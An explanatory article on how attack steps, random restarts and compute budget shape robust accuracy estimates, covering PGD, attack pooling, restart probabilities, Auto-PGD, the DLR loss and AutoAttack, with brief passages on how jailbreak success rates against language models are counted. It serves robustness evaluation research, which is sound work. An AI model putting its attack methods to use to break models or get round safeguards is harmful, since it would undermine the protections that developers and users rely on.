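# Attack iterations, restarts and compute budget in adversarial robustness estimates

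## What does a robust accuracy figure measure, and where does the attack's budget enter?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving right answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. Someone with a copy of the network can often make it misclassify a picture it had classified correctly by changing the pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, though *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) uses the term for any input designed to force a wrong output, including spam, malware and road signs. With a language model, the altered input is usually a reworded or lengthened prompt, and the wrong output is text that the developer trained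 the model to refuse to write.

Which alterations count depends on the threat model, a set of rules the evaluator fixes beforehand about what an attacker wants, knows and may do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Evaluators usually choose between white-box access, where the attacker has every parameter of the model, and black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Image researchers mostly define capability by a single number, the perturbation bound ε (epsilon). Under the common "ℓ∞" rule, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 255 and a bound of 8, a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Researchers assume that such a small change does not alter the image's true class. Carlini and colleagues concede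 that real attackers are not bound by this rule, but they think a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of a fixed set of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after each has been attacked. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe it as the percentage of points for which the attack could not find an adversarial example. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs on which the attack worked. The two do not always add up to 100%, because some researchers leave inputs that the model misclassified before the attack out of the ASR. For example, if a model classifies 80 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly and 40 under attack, its robust accuracy is 40%. With the 20 initially misclassified pictures left out,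 the ASR is 50%, because the attack succeeded on 40 of the remaining 80.

For language models there is no correct label to compare with, so a judge (a person or a program) has to decide whether a response counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading. The published figure is normally the share of attack goals met (for example, getting help with a phishing website), and an attacker may have made hundreds of attempts at each goal.

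### The worst case and its two bounds

Readers tend to take a robust accuracy of 50% to mean that half the inputs are safe from every change the threat model allows. That is a statement about a worst case. Write f for the model, x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs, y₁ to yₙ for their right labels and d for the distance between two inputs. The true robust accuracy is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε }

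The term 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over every permitted version x′ of input i, so one wrong answer anywhere inside the bound sets that input's score to 0.

Random sampling is a poor way to find that minimum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random trials have slightly under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Checking every permitted image is also infeasible. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 levels (up to eight steps up or down, or unchanged), the number of permitted versions has more than 3,700 digits.

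Cleverer exact methods exploit the network's structure, but they can have too many cases to check. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to linear equations that a computer can solve easily, but n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would give fast methods for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one. Their algorithm avoided most of the case-splitting in practice and handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 units, which have up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that verification is coNP-hard (coNP is the counterpart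 of NP for questions of the form "is there no such input?") even with one hidden layer and one output.

An attack replaces the minimum over all permitted versions with a minimum over the few that the attacker happens to visit. Every adversarial example found this way is real, so the input rightly loses its place among the robust ones. A failed search settles much less. As Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, notes, the evaluator still does not know whether a different attack would have fooled the model on that input. The figure from any attack, call it A, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A proof works from the other side. Certified accuracy, C, is the share of inputs for which somebody has proved that no allowed change alters the right answer, and some robust inputs may lack a proof. So

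C ≤ R ≤ A

The gap can be wide. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed all three quantities for some small handwritten-digit classifiers. They wrote the network and the allowed changes as linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU unit whose state was in doubt, and had a solver either find an adversarial example or prove that none existed. For one network, at a bound of 0.4 on pixel values between 0 and 1, robust accuracy was 60.78% under a standard gradient attack, while the exact figure was 51.02% and the best earlier proof had guaranteed only 37.51%. The attack had missed adversarial examples for almost one test image in ten. For a network with the same layout at a bound of 0.1, the attack and exact figures were much closer, at 95.89% and 95.62%.

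Such exact answers are rare. The networks that Tjeng and colleagues solved completely had at most a few thousand units, and one pass over the test set still took about ten hours on eight processors. On another network of the same size, the solver hit its time limit on some images and could only place robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. Engineers therefore choose between complete verifiers, which settle every input if given enough time, and incomplete ones. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) restates that complete verifiers rely on a branching search whose running time can grow exponentially, while incomplete verifiers use a faster approximation that leaves some inputs undecided.

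*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that a certificate gives a minimum accuracy that holds against any attacker who stays within the perturbation bound, whereas an attack-based figure covers only the fixed set of attacks that were run. Carlini and colleagues add that neither kind of result proves anything about inputs other than those tested. Most published robustness figures come from attacks, so from here on we ask how good an upper bound they give on true robust accuracy.

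### How the search works

The score 1[f(x′) = y] jumps from 1 to 0 and has no slope for an attacker to follow. Attackers use a loss instead, a number that rises smoothly as the model moves away from the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the worst case in those terms, as the average over the data of

max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : δ in S }

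where θ stands for the weights of the model, L for the loss, δ for the change to the input and S for the set of allowed changes. Finding that maximum is the attacker's job. The standard tool for it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an ℓ∞ bound repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value moved a little. The sign function sgn keeps the direction and throws the rate away, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then pulls any value that has strayed outside the allowed set x + S back to its nearest edge. Take the pixel that starts at 100 with a bound of 8, and let the step size be 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value reaches 108 after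 four steps, and from the fifth step on the projection returns it to 108 each time. (A single step of size ε from the original image is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which Carlini and colleagues advise against using alone.)

The loss has many separate peaks inside the bound, and which one a run climbs depends on where it starts. Evaluators therefore often start the attack at a random point within the bound, then rerun it from another, which is called a random restart. Mądry and colleagues found that the peaks around a given image are far apart but have very similar heights. They conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients would do significantly better than PGD.

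### The bound and the budget

The perturbation bound ε limits which inputs the attacker may give the model, while the compute budget limits how thoroughly the attacker searches them, here through the number of steps and restarts. Raising ε can lower the true robust accuracy R because the model must withstand larger perturbations, whereas adding steps can change only the estimate A. Carlini and colleagues, like many others, call ε a "perturbation budget", which makes the two limits easy to confuse.

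Carlini and colleagues think the compute budget should not be part of the threat model for white-box attacks on classifiers. They see few reasonable settings in which an attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, so a defence that survives only the shorter attack is not robust. On this view, the budget is a property of the measurement. Others borrow from classical security, where engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) imagine two language models asked for a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt, yet after ten attempts both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. That difference matters if each attempt uses up some of the attacker's resources. The first view seems right for a small classifier that anyone can attack overnight, and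 the second becomes more persuasive as attacks require more resources or when a provider can limit access.

Studies measure an attack's budget in different units. Classifier studies count steps and restarts. One step of plain PGD needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass for the gradient, so 100 steps with 10 restarts on 10,000 images takes ten million of each. Studies of language models more often count attempts (separate tries at one request) or queries (calls to the model). These counts don't correspond to a fixed amount of work, since one step of a gradient attack on a language model may involve testing over a hundred candidate prompts, while a template attack sends one. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations (basic arithmetic operations), and the total can be converted to energy, GPU-hours or dollars.

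### Pooling the attempts

To measure worst-case robustness, an evaluator who makes several attempts on each input counts the input as robust only if every attempt fails. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used this rule, starting PGD from 1, 10 or 100 random points and counting a success if any run fooled the network. Goodfellow calls the general method attack bundling and treats n random restarts as n attacks in the bundle. The common alternative was to compute an error rate for each attack and report the highest, which can badly understate the model's vulnerability. In Goodfellow's example, there are n inputs and n attacks, and attack i fools the model only on input i. Each attack then has an error rate of 1/n, so with a hundred attacks the highest reported rate is 1%, even though an attacker who tries them all succeeds on every input.

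Pooling also gives the estimate a direction. After N attempts the pooled figure is

A(N) = (1/n) Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′ᵢₐ) = yᵢ] : a = 1, …, N }

where x′ᵢₐ is the altered version of input i that attempt a produced. One more attempt adds one more term to each minimum, which can turn a 1 into a 0 and can never do the reverse. A(N) therefore falls or stays level as N grows, and it never drops below R. An evaluator can even stop working on an input at its first failure and, as Goodfellow recommends, spend the remaining computation on the inputs that have so far survived.

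This assumes a deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. Some defences add random noise on every call. If such a model classifies an image correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which is 37% when p is 0.99 and N is 100. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Resubmitting the same image steadily lowered measured accuracy, but accuracy stayed constant when the noise was fixed in advance. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which presents another randomised classifier, notes that even an unaltered image will probably trigger a rejection if someone submits it often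 enough. This decline is a real weakness if an attacker needs only one mistake, but it is not evidence that an adversarial example exists. Goodfellow suggests judging each altered input by its average result over many calls.

Language models usually sample their responses at random, so the rule for counting successes matters a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first figure used the best of 392 sampled responses to each request, and the second used a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages estimate different things.

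Pooling also assumes that the attacker can try repeatedly before anything is at stake. Goodfellow lists exceptions, such as a service that bans accounts after suspicious inputs or an attacker with too little time to run many attacks. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid being banned by testing attacks offline.

In a hypothetical example, a deterministic model classifies five unaltered images correctly, and an evaluator runs PGD on each from three random starting points.

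| Picture | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | robust |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | not robust |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | not robust |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | not robust |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | robust |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The three runs give an average robust accuracy of 67%, and the worst single run gives 60%. Pooling them gives 40%, because the second and third runs each fooled the model on a picture that the other runs had missed. As the runs are added in order, the pooled figure falls from 80% to 60% to 40%. In reverse order, it would start at 60%, fall to 40% after the second run and stay there. A fourth restart might still fool the model on picture 1 or picture 5, but the other three pictures would still count as not robust, whatever it found.

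## How far does measured accuracy fall as steps and restarts are added?

For classifiers trained to resist attack, extra steps and restarts usually lower measured robust accuracy by a few percentage points. Nearly all of the drop from extra steps comes within the first hundred. Restarts keep finding new failures for much longer. On one network, a thousand restarts lowered accuracy by more than four points after running the attack for more steps had lowered it by almost nothing. Extra steps and restarts matter little for networks with ordinary training, because a short attack can already reduce their accuracy to zero. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, cut such a network from 96.0% accuracy to 0.0% with a 20-step attack.

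### The figures from 2017

Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training: while a network learns, an attack keeps generating adversarial examples against it, and the network trains on those in place of the original images. Their first network read MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, under a perturbation bound of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1. It classified 98.8% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then ran PGD with more steps, more random starts, and both. (In tables like these, "20 restarts" means 20 runs in all, counting the first.)

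| MNIST network | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps per run | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps per run | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Robust accuracy fell from 93.2% under the weakest of these attacks, which took 40 steps per image, to 89.3% under the strongest, which took 2,000. That 3.9-point drop raised the error rate from 6.8% to 10.7%, so the strongest attack found over 50% more failures than the weakest.

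Mądry and colleagues' second network classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network got 87.3% of the unaltered images right, 56.1% after a single large step, 50.0% after PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. The 50.0% came from the same 7-step attack they had used thousands of times in training. They stopped at 20 steps because other settings did not lower the figure by much, and they reported no restarts for this network.

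### A hundred thousand starts

The belief that a short attack is nearly as good as a long one comes largely from another experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They took five test images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the bound around each image, and continued each run until its loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no outliers. This held for both adversarially trained and ordinary networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones. In a smaller set of 20 runs per image, the loss also levelled off after a few steps.

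This clustering led them to conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient-based attack, and so to infer that a network robust to PGD would also be robust to other gradient-based attacks. Their MNIST results gave the conjecture some support. With 40 steps and one start, accuracy was 93.2% under plain PGD, 94.0% under an attack using a different loss function, and 92.7% under an attack aimed at particular wrong classes. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss might exist, but thought gradient methods would rarely find them.

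Robust accuracy counts correct answers, and the loss in these plots does not always determine whether an answer is correct. That loss is cross-entropy, which equals −ln q when the network assigns probability q to the right class. The answer is wrong if some other class has a probability above q. Suppose one run ends with 0.35 on the right class and the remaining 0.65 spread evenly over the nine others, about 0.07 each. The loss is 1.05 and the network still answers correctly. If a second run ends with 0.45 on the right class and 0.50 on a single wrong one, its loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 guarantees a right answer and a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. Between those values either is possible, so 100,000 runs with nearly equal losses could include a few that end in a wrong answer.

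Five images are also very few. In the MNIST table, going from 1 run to 20 at 40 steps changed the result for 2.8% of the test images. At that rate, a random sample of five would include no such image about 87% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that separate runs on an image usually reach about the same loss. It provides little evidence about the few images on which one run in a hundred gives a different result, and those images determine how far robust accuracy falls.

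### A thousand restarts on one network

The clearest case is a network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained adversarially on a shrunken version of the ImageNet photograph collection, then for five passes on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack with the usual bound of 8, it kept 57.4% accuracy, 11.6 points above the figure Mądry and colleagues had reported. A 100-step attack lowered that only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, who was not on the team, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%.

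The last two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Mosbach attacked only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. If those 1,000 were a random sample, a network with 57.2% accuracy on the full set would score between about 54% and 60% on them 95% of the time. The choice of images could therefore explain a point or two of the gap, but probably not all of it. Since the extra steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, the restarts must account for most of the remaining gap.

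This drop did not appear at a smaller budget. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) attacked the same network with 40 steps and five restarts, using a larger step size, and measured 57.7%, slightly above the original figure. An evaluator comparing one run with five would have concluded that restarts made no difference.

The compute required explains why few people go further. Carmon and colleagues needed 30 minutes on four graphics cards to run 200 steps per image over the full test set, on a network of the same design. At that rate, Mosbach's 100,000 steps per image would take about 25 hours for 1,000 images and about ten days for the full test set, although dropping each image once it is misclassified would save roughly half that time.

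Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that their network still scored 7.1 points higher than the older one. If anything, this comparison understates the newer network's lead, because the older network's 45.8% came from an attack with 20 steps and a single start, and a thousand restarts would presumably have lowered it too.

### Other networks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence in *ME-Net*, but they also ran unusually long attacks on networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method. The table gives robust accuracy after a single run of each length. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects.

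| Collection | 7 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | – | 93.2% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| SVHN | 52.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.2% | 45.6% | 45.2% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 23.3% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% |

Going from 100 steps to 1,000 took ten times the compute and lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points. On three of the four collections, accuracy fell much more between 7 and 20 steps, by 0.9 to 4.1 points.

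Yang and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 network with repeated runs of 100 steps, each from a random start. Accuracy was 43.4% after 10 runs, 42.7% after 20 and 41.7% after 50. A single run of 1,000 steps had left accuracy at 45.0%, compared with 43.4% for ten runs of 100 steps, which use the same total number of steps. Accuracy was still falling after the 20th run, but more slowly, by about 0.03 points per run compared with about 0.07 between the 10th and 20th.

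Measured accuracy hardly fell for other networks. Carmon and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled photographs and tuned the attack specifically against it. With five restarts, accuracy was 62.9% after 20 steps and 62.5% after both 40 and 60. With 40 steps, it was 62.7% after 2 restarts, 62.4% after 10 and 62.3% after 20. They estimated that accuracy fell by about 0.2 points between 5 and 20 restarts, while repeating the same attack changed it by around 0.05 points.

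Carmon and colleagues also checked for a misclassification at every step of every run, instead of only at the end. A run can reach a misclassified image and then move back to a correctly classified one, so checking only the last image would count it as a failed attack. Although the curve was flat, they warned that far more steps or restarts might lower the measured accuracy further, and cited Mosbach's check as the reason.

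A more recent network behaved similarly. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using adversarial examples saved from earlier in training. Its robust accuracy was 52.23% against a 40-step attack, 52.13% at 200 steps and 52.10% at both 500 and 1,000. With 40 steps per run, it was 51.94% after 5 restarts, 51.86% after 10 and 51.82% after 20. They interpreted these small falls as a sign that the attack was reaching its full strength. Their other results suggest that stronger attacks were available. On a version of the network trained for longer, robust accuracy was 52.97% with 40 steps and five restarts, but 49.79% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

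| Network | Steps per run | Fewest runs | Most runs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 40 | 93.2% (1 run) | 90.4% (20 runs) | 2.8 points |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 baseline | 100 | 45.1% (1 run) | 41.7% (50 runs) | 3.4 points |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 62.7% (2 runs) | 62.3% (20 runs) | 0.4 points |
| Mahdi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 52.23% (1 run) | 51.82% (20 runs) | 0.4 points |
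| Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 57.2% (1 run) | 52.9% (1,000 runs, 1,000 images) | 4.3 points |

The two networks whose accuracy barely changed were trained with a version of TRADES, which penalises a network when its output on an altered image differs from its output on the original. The other three were trained on adversarial examples, following Mądry and colleagues. Perhaps the TRADES penalty leaves fewer images on which an attack succeeds only from a rare starting point. This is only a guess, because none of these studies varied the training method while holding the attack fixed. The Hendrycks network also looked flat at five restarts, and the two flat curves stop at 20 runs, so they might still fall with more.

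A fall of a few points matters most when comparing defences, because new defences often claim gains of about that size. The ME-Net defence of Yang and colleagues deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.4 points above their baseline under one run of 100 steps, but only 3.1 points above it under 50 runs. Some of that narrowing occurs because the deletions are random, so each new run gives the attack another chance to meet a deletion pattern that lets it succeed.

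In other comparisons, adding restarts does not change which model is more robust. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, found that image networks that subtract one attention map (a set of weights on the parts of an image) from another are easier to attack with small perturbations than networks with standard attention. Their main results averaged the attack success rate over several runs. When they instead gave PGD three random starts per image, success rates rose on all four image datasets, but the networks with subtraction were still more vulnerable at small perturbations. Three starts is a light test and would not have exposed the drop that Mosbach found.

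### The chance that a restart succeeds

A short calculation shows how a network can look stable at 5 or 20 restarts and still lose several points at 1,000. Take one image, one deterministic network and a PGD attack with a set number of steps. Everything that happens in a run then follows from its starting point, so some fixed share p of the possible starting points leads to an adversarial example. This p is the per-attempt success probability for that image. Each random restart succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the earlier ones went. One run fails with probability 1 − p, and R runs all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself R times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

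P(R) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

If each restart has an independent 1% chance of finding an adversarial example for an image, then 20 restarts succeed 18% of the time and 100 restarts succeed 63% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes just under 300 restarts. An evaluator who stops at 20 will record the image as robust about four times in five, even though the attack can reach an adversarial example.

Each test image has its own p, so the expected robust accuracy over n images is

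A(R) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴿ

Putting the average p into the first formula overstates the effect of restarts. On the MNIST network, a single 40-step run succeeded on 6.8% of images. If every image had a p of 6.8%, 20 runs would have cut robust accuracy to about 24%, but Mądry and colleagues measured 90.4%. Most images must therefore have a p very close to 0 or 1, and restarts matter only for the minority in between.

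The figures allow a rough estimate of that minority's size. The attack first succeeds on an image between the 21st and 50th runs with probability (1 − p)²⁰ − (1 − p)⁵⁰, which peaks at 33% when p is about 3%. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues attacked lost 1.0 point of accuracy over those runs, so at least 3% of its test images, or about 300, probably had an intermediate p.

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 images shows how such a minority affects the curve. Every run succeeds on 430 of the images, no run succeeds on 520, and each run has a 1% chance (p) of succeeding on each of the remaining 50.

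| Runs | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected robust accuracy | 57.0% | 56.8% | 56.1% | 53.8% | 52.0% |

The first five runs lower measured accuracy by 0.2 points, and the next 995 lower it by another 4.8. I chose the mixture of p to give numbers similar to those for the Hendrycks network, and many other mixtures would produce a similar curve.

The formula limits how fast accuracy can fall. Run R + 1 is expected to find pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴿ new failures on image i, and that amount shrinks as R grows, so on average new failures never arrive faster than before. For the network of Carmon and colleagues, the last 10 of the 20 restarts lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points, or roughly one image in 10,000 per restart. Another thousand restarts could therefore lower it by anywhere from nothing to about ten points. A ten-point loss would require many images with a tiny pᵢ, which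 seems unlikely, but 20 restarts are too few to rule out a loss like the one Mosbach found.

### Why extra steps stop helping sooner

Most of the drop in accuracy comes in the first steps of a run because the allowed set is small and PGD crosses it quickly. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues moved each pixel value by 2 per step within a bound of 8 on either side of the original. A value that starts at the wrong end of its range must move 16 units, which takes eight steps. A 7-step run can leave it short, and a 20-step run has more steps than it needs. On MNIST the step was 0.01 and the full range 0.6, so crossing it takes 60 steps. That fits the results, since going from 40 steps to 100 lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 1.4 points and going on to 1,000 lowered it by only 0.2 more.

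Once most pixel values have reached the end of their allowed range that the gradient favours, the image changes only where the gradient switches direction. By then, the run has climbed most of the way up the loss peak above its starting point. More steps may raise the loss slightly, particularly if the attacker shrinks the step size, but they seldom move the image to a different peak.

Extra steps raise p in the formula until runs settle, then barely change it. Restarts raise R, and the chance of success keeps growing with R for any image whose p is above zero. Suppose p for an image settles at 1% by 100 steps. A single run of 10,000 steps then has about a 1% chance of fooling the network on that image, while 100 runs of 100 steps use the same total number of steps and have a 63% chance.

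## How much do step size and the division of the budget matter?

Two attacks can make the same number of gradient computations and still give very different robust accuracies if they differ in step size, loss function or number of restarts. Croce and Hein compared step sizes and loss functions on 43 networks, giving every attack 100 steps and five restarts. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the best fixed step size and 54.0% with a step size that adapted during the run. Changing the loss function as well lowered it to 48.5%. A few networks account for almost all of that last drop, but an evaluator does not know beforehand whether a new defence will be one of them.

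### A fixed step that is too large or too small

The pixel in the earlier example starts at 100 and may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the loss is highest when it is at 103. With a step of 16, any move overshoots 103 and lands on an end of the range, so the value jumps between 92 and 108 for the rest of the run. With a step of 2, it climbs to 102 and then alternates between 102 and 104. A step of 0.08 would settle very close to 103, but a run that starts at 92 instead needs about 140 steps to get there, so a 100-step run stops short. In a real image, the best value for each pixel also shifts as the other pixels change, so a run that oscillates on many pixels at once may never settle on a high loss.

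Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, where ε is the perturbation bound. The loss levelled off after a few steps for all but the smallest sizes, which did not reach a higher loss. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. The table shows robust accuracy on four of their networks with 100 steps, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. The last column shows Auto-PGD, their adaptive method.

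| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.8% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

The largest step is the worst choice on the first three networks, by 1 to 4 points, but the best on the fourth, by almost ten. Croce and Hein suspect that defences like Zhang and Wang's distort the loss so badly that ordinary gradient ascent fails, and that PGD with a huge step works there as a kind of informed random search. Even the 57.3% estimate was far too high for that network, whose robust accuracy fell to 36.6% once they added other attacks.

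An earlier remedy, from *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019), was to draw a random step size for every pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and twice the intended average. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 random-size steps left 45.9% accuracy, against 47.0% for 20 fixed ones. With 100 steps, the figures were 45.2% and 45.3%. Ten restarts of 20 fixed steps also gave 45.2%, but took up to twice the computation of a single 100-step run.

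### Auto-PGD step by step

Auto-PGD takes the total number of steps, N, as its only setting and derives the step sizes from it. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In each update, the method computes where plain PGD would go, moves three quarters of the way there, adds a quarter of the previous move as momentum, and projects the result back inside the bound.

The method reviews the step size at checkpoints placed at fixed fractions of N. The first fraction is 0.22, and each gap after that is 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. For a run of 100 steps, this puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

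1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The first condition detects oscillation, since a run that keeps overshooting raises the loss on only some of its steps. The second detects cycling, where most steps raise the loss but the run never beats its earlier best. Whenever the step size is halved, the run also continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to start them from the best available point.

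With a bound of 8, the step size starts at 16 and can fall to 0.125 by step 93 of a 100-step run. Early steps can therefore cross the whole allowed range, while late ones make fine adjustments. The schedule stretches with the total number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. At step 100 the longer run is still taking steps of size 16, because it doesn't reach its first checkpoint, where the step size can first fall, until step 220. Croce and Hein found that with larger budgets the loss rose more slowly and ended higher.

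On the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than all six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 32 of the 43 networks. Where a fixed-step version did better, it mostly used the extreme step of 2ε against defences that make gradients uninformative. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, Auto-PGD's gain was often only a few tenths of a percentage point. Its main benefit is that users don't have to guess the step size, as the best fixed size varied between networks.

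### What the loss and the target class cost

PGD can waste steps when it uses cross-entropy, because the gradient can round to zero. Suppose a network gives the right class a score of 10, the runner-up 8 and the third class 5, with all other scores far lower. The probability of the right class is then about 88%, and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any image, but that probability now differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds the difference to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD takes a hundred steps without moving. Croce and Hein saw a version of this on a published CIFAR-10 network, where almost every gradient entry was zero until they divided the scores by a constant.

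They proposed a loss that such rescaling does not affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities. If z_y is the score of the right class, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores in order, and the maximum below covers every class i except the right one,

DLR = − (z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

In the example, the DLR loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and the multiplication doesn't change it. The loss turns positive only when the answer is wrong. DLR doesn't always work better than cross-entropy, though. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD left 44.6% accuracy with cross-entropy and about 46% with DLR. An evaluator who wants to guard against both kinds of failure has to run both losses and split the budget between them.

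Covering several target classes takes a larger share of the budget. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and usually pushes toward whichever wrong class is currently closest. A targeted attack pushes toward one chosen wrong class for the whole run, so covering nine classes takes nine runs. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts with one run at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, using Auto-PGD and the DLR loss. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was 1.8 points on the network of Mądry and colleagues and more than 12 on one by Kim and Wang. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts did better on six of nine networks. The comparison is not quite fair, because nine runs of 100 steps use 1.8 times as much compute as five. The extra compute can hardly explain a gap of 12 points, but it might explain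 part of the smaller ones.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack builds these choices into a fixed procedure, so users don't have to tune anything. It runs four attacks in order and drops each image as soon as one of them succeeds on it.

| Attack | What it runs | Passes per surviving image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | about 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | about 1,800 |
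| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

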